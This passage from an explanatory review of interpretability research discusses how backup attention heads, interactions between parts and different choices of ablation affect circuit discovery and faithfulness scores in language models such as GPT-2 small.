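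An ablation is a counterfactual test of whether the output would have been different if one part had been different. Such a test can miss causes when each of several would have been enough to produce the effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard example from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so testing one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a network, two neurons might each push a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one changes almost nothing, as with the inputs to an OR gate.

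In an example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's rock would have. Her throw caused the break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption and expects ordinary ablation to find the primary part but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup restores only part of the effect. A perfect backup would hide the primary part too, and the backups in GPT-2 small come close to doing so.

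Researchers can look for preemption by ablating the parts they already know and searching again. With overdetermination, they have no known part to start from, so they may have to search over sets of parts. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, because the effects of different parts usually add up and each one still makes a measurable difference. Mueller argues that missing a few parts could still matter because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missing parts wouldn't be a random sample.

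Redundancy is one example of an interaction, where the effect of one part depends on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure it for a single head by comparing the two directions of patching:

interaction = score lost by noising the head − score gained by denoising it

For name mover 9.9, noising causes a loss of 0.29 and denoising a gain of 2.58, so the interaction is −2.28. The head makes a large difference when the rest of the model is running on a corrupted sentence, but a small one in a normal run. It ranks first among all heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising.

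Interactions also make it hard to predict the effect of a group of heads. Replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads with those from a three-name sentence lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit push the output towards the right name while the circuit is working, and towards the wrong name once it has been removed.

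### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model and named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer before and after replacing one attention layer's output with its output from another prompt.

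After some of these ablations, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as a cause, can't explain such redundancy in general, though it may still explain it in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident and so favours networks that can cope with the loss, but they didn't test this. Because they ablated whole layers, they also couldn't tell which heads compensated.

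### Searching again after a knockout

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the discovery of the backup heads into a general procedure. It looks for heads that become more important after others have gone:

1. Choose a set S of parts already known to matter, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate one candidate head in the intact model, and record how the logits change.
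3. Ablate S. Then ablate the candidate as well, and record how the logits change between these two runs.
4. Calculate the size of each change, and subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 3.
5. Repeat for every candidate, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the normal run, averaged over the prompts. Raising all the logits equally counts as no change, because it doesn't affect the softmax output. The procedure can be run without the right answer. An irrelevant head scores zero, and so does a head that matters equally with and without S.

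Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a part that does nothing. Suppose an OR gate reads *s* and its backup *b*, and no other part reads *n*. While *s* is on, *b* and *n can have the same activation, and slightly changing or ablating either one has no effect on the output, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. After *s* is removed, ablating *b* changes the output, but ablating *n* still doesn't.

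Removing all of S at once can also reveal backups that testing pairs would miss. A backup might act only when two of the name movers are missing, and no test that removes one name mover at a time would find it.

On the indirect-object task, a documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method that used only the intact model. The higher figure might simply have reflected the damage caused by removing the name movers, so Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. When those sets were removed instead, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance.

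They also tested whether the top eight heads did the repair. They removed the name movers and froze these eight heads' outputs at their values from the normal run, so that the heads couldn't respond to the loss. The score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented backups instead. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

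Adding the eight heads to the circuit made it more complete, by a measure that compares how much the circuit and the model each lose when the name movers go:

incompleteness = |drop in the model's score − drop in the circuit's score|

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit, without the backups | 0.474 |
| Primary circuit plus random heads | 0.499 |
| Documented circuit | 0.300 |
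| Primary circuit plus the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation | 0.236 |
| Primary circuit plus the eight heads with the largest effect after the name movers are removed | 0.181 |

The last row shows that a low incompleteness score can be misleading. Those eight heads were chosen without subtracting their effect in the intact model, so they include heads that matter even in the intact model. They give the lowest incompleteness, but knocking them out along with the name movers has quite a different effect on the output from knocking out the documented backups, and it disturbs the model more on unrelated text. The measure also tests only one choice of the set K, the name movers. Wang and colleagues found the worst mismatches with sets that mixed several classes of heads, so a circuit could score well here and still be badly incomplete.

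The evidence from other tests and models is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism and compared the ranking with how much repair each head performed, which they measured by freezing the head. The correlation was positive in 11 of the tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other language models, the selected heads completed an induction circuit better than random heads, but they beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. The method also has to start from a set of known parts, so it can't find two redundant parts if both are still unknown.

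### Searching over sets of parts

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to find interacting parts without a known starting set, using an idea from the philosophical literature on preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's can hit it. To show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it and ask what would have happened without her throw. The bottle would have survived, so her throw counts as a cause.

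The equivalent in a network is to put corrupted activations into some heads while holding later heads at their normal outputs, so that the later ones can't compensate. On the indirect-object task, ordinary noising gives an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which makes the backups look more important. Averaged over different choices of which later heads to hold fixed, the effects are 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

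The JuntaLearner algorithm learns which sets of heads to test. It gives each head an adjustable number that sets how likely the head is to be drawn. At each step it draws several sets, corrupts the heads in each, measures how much the task score falls, and adjusts the numbers to favour the sets that lowered the score most. The sets start large and shrink during training. A large set can contain both a primary head and its backup, so corrupting it reveals their joint effect. The smaller sets then help to separate the heads that matter from the rest. Finally, the algorithm ranks all the heads, and the top ones form the circuit.

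The researchers compared this ranking with one made by noising single heads, on five tasks in each of three models. They averaged the results over circuit sizes, giving small circuits more weight. The kill score again measures the damage from removing the circuit, and the net score subtracts the damage to other tasks.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
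| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

With one setting per model, the gain over single heads is tiny. The tuned results look better partly because the researchers chose each setting for its high score on the reported measure. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed, an idea from the story about Suzy and Billy, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it improved the net score but reduced the other two. Starting with large sets worked better in all three models than training on single heads throughout. JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage is speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact single-head scoring.

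### Removing a circuit and looking for another

A more direct check is to delete a whole circuit and repeat the search on what remains. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for a task about living and non-living things. A person is likely to come next after "The bridge was inspected by the", and something like a storm after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things and events.

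Researchers found circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They then removed each circuit's edges and ran the same search again to find a replacement circuit. The best replacement had a faithfulness below 0.05% in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacements had a faithfulness between 1.6% and 5.6%.

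This is weaker evidence against a backup than it appears, because there was little left for the second search to find. With the 20 edges ablated, the entire remaining model had a faithfulness of only 0.014 to 0.056, so the new search added little to an ordinary removal test. The circuits also relied heavily on the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which may supply many later routes with information about the verb. If a backup route also starts with that connection, removing it disables both routes. Punzo and colleagues caution that their search could have missed a backup that is spread over many edges or that needs a different search objective.

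Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found many alternative sets of layers that can retrieve the same fact. They used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and asked which layers have to process the tokens of the name before the model can answer "German". To test whether layers could be skipped, they passed the vector for "Angela Merkel" directly to a later layer and filled the skipped layers with activations for "Bill Gates". If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. The search makes the longest jump that works, then repeats from there until the model can answer without further processing at the name's tokens.

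The first search must finish by the earliest layer at which the name's vector is already good enough in a normal run. A second search without that limit found a different path for 80.1% of 2,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and for 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the alternative paths averaged 9.5 layers and ended around layer 14, while the usual paths averaged 5.9 layers and ended around layer 5. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the usual path to the end of the alternative also worked.

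The two studies' findings are compatible because they address different questions. Punzo and colleagues looked for a compact set of edges that could do the task without the original ones. Hochman and colleagues rerouted information between whole layers, and their alternative paths could share layers with the usual ones as long as the paths differed. In a normal run, no layer receives the output of a layer ten layers earlier as its entire input. The alternative paths therefore show what the layers can compute. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these paths in normal runs or whether they are left over from training.

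### Does a backup belong to the mechanism?

A head that contributes only after another has been ablated doesn't cause the model's normal behaviour, so there is a good case for leaving it out of an account of that behaviour. Nobody ablates heads when a model is answering ordinary prompts, and McGrath and colleagues point out that robustness to such damage looks like a waste of parameters. They ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that produces the effect in the intact model or with the parts that compensate for its loss, and leave the question open. Including backups also makes it harder to say where a circuit ends. Ablating the backups might cause further heads to compensate, and a researcher who kept adding heads this way could end up including much of the network.

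The argument for including backups is that people who edit or prune a model need to know how it will behave afterwards. Someone relying on a circuit without backups would wrongly predict that GPT-2 small will fail when its name movers are removed. The freezing experiment also shows that the backups contribute to the damaged model's output. Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation should cover how responsibility shifts when a circuit fails, as well as how the intact model works.

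Many backups are active in a normal run, though both arguments assume they are idle. Gong and colleagues measured a direct contribution from the eight documented backups of 0.57 while the name movers were working and 1.68 after they were removed. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, three of the heads most like the name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same total effect whether or not the name movers are present. Wang and colleagues had selected backups by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, so a head that was useful all along could qualify. These three heads should be in the circuit even if it covers only normal behaviour.

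Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that compensation never involves a part switching on. They tested this by changing the strength of a signal gradually instead of removing it. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carry much of the model's judgement that a statement is true or false. They moved these neurons from their normal value (a dose of 1), through a neutral midpoint (0), to their value for the opposite statement (−1), and measured what later parts contributed at each dose. A part that switches on should stay flat and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

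contribution = constant + γ × dose

When γ is negative, the later part opposes the signal, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

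The results support a gradual response better than a sudden one, but with only five doses, other smooth curves remain possible. The main experiments also covered only one true-or-false task, and the researchers had picked parts whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. Gong and colleagues' results are consistent with a gradual response, since the backups in GPT-2 small responded more strongly as more name movers were removed.

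Head 11.2 is one of the eight documented backups, but that label describes only its behaviour after the name movers are removed, when it raises the score by 0.24. In the intact model it lowers the score by 0.36, so an account of normal behaviour would have to include it as a head that pushes the model away from the right answer.

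## How the faithfulness score changes with the way it is measured

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit depends on both the 26 heads they chose and how they tested them. Miller and colleagues broke the test into six choices and remeasured the circuit under several combinations of those choices.

### Six choices

| Choice | Options | What Wang and colleagues chose |
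|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | heads and MLP layers; separate queries, keys and values; neurons; learned features | heads |
| Type of component ablated | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, resampled, or noise | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only specified ones | specified ones |
| Direction | noising or denoising | noising |
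| Set ablated | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Conmy and colleagues, for example, replaced edges instead of nodes, and at every token position they used activations from corrupted inputs instead of averages.

The expected result depends on whether a test noises or restores activations, and whether it does so inside or outside the circuit. In a normal run, noising the circuit should break the behaviour, while noising everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's normal activations should bring back the right answer, while restoring everything else shouldn't. Researchers have measured faithfulness both by noising everything else and by restoring the circuit, but the two aren't equivalent. When the circuit is restored, later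 parts of the model outside it can receive its normal activations and contribute to the answer, whereas noising everything else blocks those routes.

### The same circuit, measured again

When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the scores were much higher. With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, which best matches how Wang and colleagues specified the circuit, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

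Other changes lowered the score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at specified ones, also consistently lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen such scores, they would have had much less confidence in their circuit and might have chosen different edges.

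Even with the original type of ablation, the score depended on the sentences. It was higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than when Mary came first. It also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences used to calculate the averages. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

The type of ablation can also change which of two circuits appears more faithful. Zhang and colleagues compared the original 26 heads with circuits of about 260 edges found by training a mask. A score of 1 means the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's.

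| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 heads chosen by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 |
| About 260 edges chosen by a trained mask | 1.486 | 1.002 |

The hand-made circuit matches the model better under mean ablation, and the trained one matches it better under resampling.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, the level of chance. Resampling lowered the accuracy of both the ablated model and the circuit to 0%, because the replacement activations always came from a player of a different sport and so favored a wrong answer. The circuit was meant to show where the model recalls the fact, so its failure to do the whole task doesn't refute the original work.

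*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges and tested the resulting circuits with resample ablation. One task was to name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits for this task in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that the score becomes more sensitive to the type of ablation as more edges are ablated, which would make the scores of small circuits the least stable.

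Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples teach a model to add 1 to every sum, so that 2 + 2 = 5. Knocking out a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers replaced their outputs with zeros, averages or activations chosen for each prompt. However, this was a removal test, which disturbed only a few heads, while a faithfulness test disturbs nearly all the rest of the model.

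### Averages and single prompts

A percentage of the logit difference recovered can mean two things. A researcher can average the logit differences over all prompts and then divide, or divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Here are two invented prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 150% |
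| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 | |

Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90%. Dividing first gives the average of 75% and 150%, which is 112.5%. Averaging first gives more weight to prompts on which the model has a strong preference, while dividing first counts all prompts equally. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by dividing first. Researchers still use both methods. Zhang and colleagues average first, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, divides first.

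Dividing first also makes the score unstable when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.01 instead of 1, the circuit would recover 15,000% of it. If the model preferred the wrong name by 0.01, the score would be −15,000%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

These outliers come from dividing by very small numbers, but scores on ordinary prompts also varied widely, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average partly because it does better than the model on some prompts and worse on others. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers also report a circuit's worst-case performance.

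### The worst cases

To find such cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso took 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones for each of three published circuits and tested all one million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the ordinary input, with resampled activations outside the circuit, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. If the model were certain of a name, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.7%.

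| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| End dates | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst pair for indirect objects began with an ordinary sentence: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Gender may also matter, because in all ten of the worst pairs they list, the right answer is a typically female name and the corrupted sentence contains only typically male ones.

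This test was harsher than the one used to find the circuits. The corrupted sentence could mention a different place and object, so the ablation removed that information too. In Wang and colleagues' account, the place and object play no role, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider the test fair. When they kept the place and object the same, the average divergence for indirect objects fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The worst pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average, and in the worst cases the circuit assigned a high probability to a wrong name.

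The end-date circuit matched the model more closely. Even in its ten worst cases, its first choice was the same as the model's. These cases scored worst because a start date such as 1694 leaves few possible endings, while the corrupted input, which always ends in 01, allows almost any.

Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common bad cases are, though it can't find the true worst case. With 1,282 independent pairs, for example, the divergence at the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

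### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour should give the same wrong answers as the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the 26 heads reproduce only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors, and circuits found by algorithms have the same problem to varying degrees. Under mean ablation, the hand-made circuit and the automated ones agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The automated circuits showed this gap even though the search algorithms were designed to match the model's entire output distribution, with no specific reward for the right answer.

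The model makes few mistakes on this task, so a search might have too few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. The gap also remained when they used a set of hard science questions, which Gemma-2 got wrong 38% of the time. A circuit with 1% of the edges kept 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its errors.

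Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. On the same science questions in Llama-3.1, a circuit with 2% of the edges preserved 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the narrow ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. With this matching, the gap disappeared on the science questions but remained on the indirect-object task for every circuit they tested.

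Higher agreement on errors isn't always an improvement. Under resampling, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the errors instead of 15.2%, but their agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Randomly guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both figures and treating agreement on errors as necessary but not sufficient.

### Rewarding performance or rewarding a match

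Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some look for parts that help the model perform the task, and others look for any part that affects its performance, including parts that harm it. A circuit that corrects the model's mistakes performs the task better than the model does, but it explains the model less accurately. The benchmark scores each goal separately.

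Both scores test a method at many circuit sizes instead of one, so that a method can't gain from a lucky cutoff. The method ranks the model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and so on, up to the whole model. At each size *k*, it calculates the rescaled faithfulness *f*, which is 1 for a perfect match. The scores are areas on a graph of *f* against *k*:

CPR = ∫ *f*(C*ₖ*) d*k*

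CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(C*ₖ*)| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. If every circuit matched the model perfectly, with an *f* of 1, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. If every circuit had an *f* of 1.5 instead, CPR would improve to 1.5 and CMD would worsen to 0.5. Leaving out the negative name movers can therefore improve CPR and worsen CMD.

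*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, a method that averages the edge rankings of four others had the highest CPR, 2.43, and a CMD of only 0.03. These two scores must come from different series of circuits, because a series with an average *f* of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. A method's good result on one score is therefore no evidence about the circuits that produced the other.

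Because *k* is on a linear scale, the areas also give 80% of their weight to circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges, although researchers usually want much smaller ones. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half of the model would still get a CMD of about 0.75. The score also depends on how the benchmark measures size. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole nodes look large. On the same task, a fast approximate method had a CMD of 0.38 when it ranked nodes and 0.03 when it ranked edges.

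*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can give a method a worse score for correctly identifying parts with strong negative effects. Such a method ranks those parts highly and includes them early, so its small circuits have a low *f*. The objection is fair if the aim is to find every influential part. But if the aim is a small circuit that behaves like the model, a circuit that includes the negative parts before the positive ones they counteract doesn't achieve it.

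Both scores use the average logit difference, so neither measures agreement on individual prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26 heads nearly match the model's average logit difference but fail to reproduce most of its errors.

### Where the threshold falls

Researchers often report the smallest circuit that reaches some level of faithfulness, such as 85%. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows how much can depend on that level. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which an attack alters the input embeddings to make the model's predictions worse and the model learns to resist it. Both still chose the right name in over 99% of indirect-object sentences. These are the numbers of edges that the same search method needed:

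| Faithfulness required | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, the two are equal at 85%, and the adversarially trained model's circuit is eight times smaller at 95%. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so circuits that appear equal may differ slightly in size. The large differences at 90% and 95% are more reliable. They also appeared in a pair of models trained on different text, and all four adversarially trained models that passed robustness checks had circuits with fewer edges than the ordinary model's.

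Elimadi doesn't count a subgraph that scores below 85% as a circuit, and by that standard the ordinary model never has the smaller circuit. But a score based on the whole curve leads to the opposite conclusion, because the area under the curve is 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the other.

The threshold also affects whether a behaviour seems to have a small circuit. In the ordinary model, 3% of the edges are enough for 85% faithfulness, but reaching 95% requires about half of them.

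The choice of corrupted input can have a similar effect. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) looks for the circuit that a protein model uses to recognise repeated sequences. The circuits that reached 85% faithfulness varied in size with the corrupted input but shared a core mechanism. A difference in size alone is therefore weak evidence that two circuits work differently.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check whether a circuit works without the rest of the model, but not what its parts represent. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a stricter test that also replaces activations inside the circuit.

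The researcher first writes down a hypothesis as a second, simpler graph and matches its nodes to parts of the model. Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C does nothing relevant. It permits two kinds of replacement:

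1. A part's activation can come from any other input for which the hypothesis gives that part the same value. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), part A can have its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
2. Anything the hypothesis calls irrelevant can come from a random input. This applies to part C, and also to any influence of the second and third numbers on part A.

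The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. An ordinary faithfulness test would replace C but leave A's activation alone, so it wouldn't detect it if A checked whether the first number was greater than 6. Scrubbing could detect this, since it might replace A's activation with one from an input that starts with 4 when the real input starts with 8.

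Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%. Combining all their claims lowered the score to 72%, because more specific claims allow more replacements and so have more ways to fail. A simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include more routes.

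The test takes a lot of computation because the algorithm treats every path through the hypothesis separately, so in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. The test also needs other inputs that share the right property, which the data may not contain.

A hypothesis can also pass the test when it is wrong or incomplete. If the repeated name in every sentence is also the name of the giver, scrubbing can't distinguish a head that detects repetition from one that detects the giver. A hypothesis that ignores the negative name movers may score too well, because removing them improves the model's performance.

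The scores are also hard to interpret. One of the developers of causal scrubbing later regretted assuming that a score such as 50% had a clear meaning. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but at lower scores it was unclear whether the explanation was mostly right or useless. These disappointing results contributed to the group's decision to stop working on interpretability. Few researchers have adopted the full test since. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation instead and describes full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

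### Different questions, different answers

The variation in scores is less worrying if each ablation tests something different. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from the same phrase in Italian shows where the model represents the language. Using "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" shows where it selects which fact to recall. These experiments should be expected to find different parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these when exploring a model, and prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle when confirming a circuit.

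Miller and colleagues largely agree, and they don't recommend one ablation for every purpose. Researchers at Redwood Research prefer resampling. They argue that excluding a part from a circuit usually means claiming that the part carries no information relevant to the task, although the model may still need the part's activations to look normal. Resampling tests exactly that claim, whereas zero and mean ablation also change the usual distribution of activations.

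This defence works only if researchers know which question they have asked. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a task where they could easily be mistaken. A model completes a line of code that contains a variable name. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, but the name varies between pairs. Swapping activations within pairs will therefore never reveal the parts that copy the name, although the model can't complete the line without them.

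Some choices can move a circuit's score from below 100% to above it without any change in what the model does. Averaging over more sentences gives a better estimate of the same quantity, and dividing before averaging changes only the arithmetic. Other choices have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues say that a circuit described as a set of edges should be tested by ablating edges.

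When more than one way of measuring faithfulness is reasonable, researchers can report how much the choice affects the result. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by keeping a set of heads fixed and measuring their effect under removal and under patching in each direction, without assuming that one circuit will be right for all three.

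## Controls: known circuits and random circuits

When a circuit scores well under one ablation and badly under another, either the circuit or the test could be wrong. It is hard to tell which in GPT-2 small, because nobody fully understands how the model does the task. Circuits found by hand aren't a reliable standard either. Conmy and colleagues used them to grade search algorithms, but warned that these circuits probably include unneeded edges and lack important ones. Researchers have therefore built models whose circuits they know in advance, and have compared published circuits with random ones.

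### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, so the variables never mix.

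One such program, X-Proportion, calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each token as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and then averages the marks up to the current position:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | y | x | z | x | w |
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |

The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, alternating. The first MLP layer computes the marks, and a head in the second attention layer averages them. The other two layers do nothing, but are required because each transformer block contains one layer of each type.

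Even here, the correct circuit depends on the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined the direct edge from the input to the averaging head. The model uses only the position of each token from this edge. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the model, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces the activation with one from another sequence, such as "z, w, w, y, x", in which the positions are still 1 to 5. This preserves the position information, so the edge can be left out of the circuit.

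| Edge | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resampling |
|---|---|---|
| input → first MLP layer | yes | yes |
| first MLP layer → averaging head | yes | yes |
| averaging head → output | yes | yes |
| input → averaging head | yes | no |

This explains a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but ran their search algorithms with resampled activations. ACDC did poorly on X-Proportion and on a second compiled program, which reverses a sequence. When they also used zero ablation in the search, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

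Miller and colleagues instead kept resampling in the search and changed which circuit counted as correct to match it. They tested ACDC and two methods they had adapted to score edges instead of nodes, one that trains a mask and one that estimates importance from gradients. All three then recovered the circuits for both programs perfectly, ranking every edge in each circuit above every edge outside it.

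So X-Proportion has two correct circuits, one for each ablation, although it has only one program and nobody disputes how it works. The circuits differ in whether supplying the positions counts as part of the task. We may therefore learn nothing about a search method from its low score against a known circuit if the person who drew up that circuit used a different ablation.

### Planting a circuit in a trained model

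Compiled models are poor substitutes for trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they never store several features in overlapping directions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers to contain chosen circuits. Of the 86 models in the collection, 85 contain circuits from compiled programs, and one contains a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

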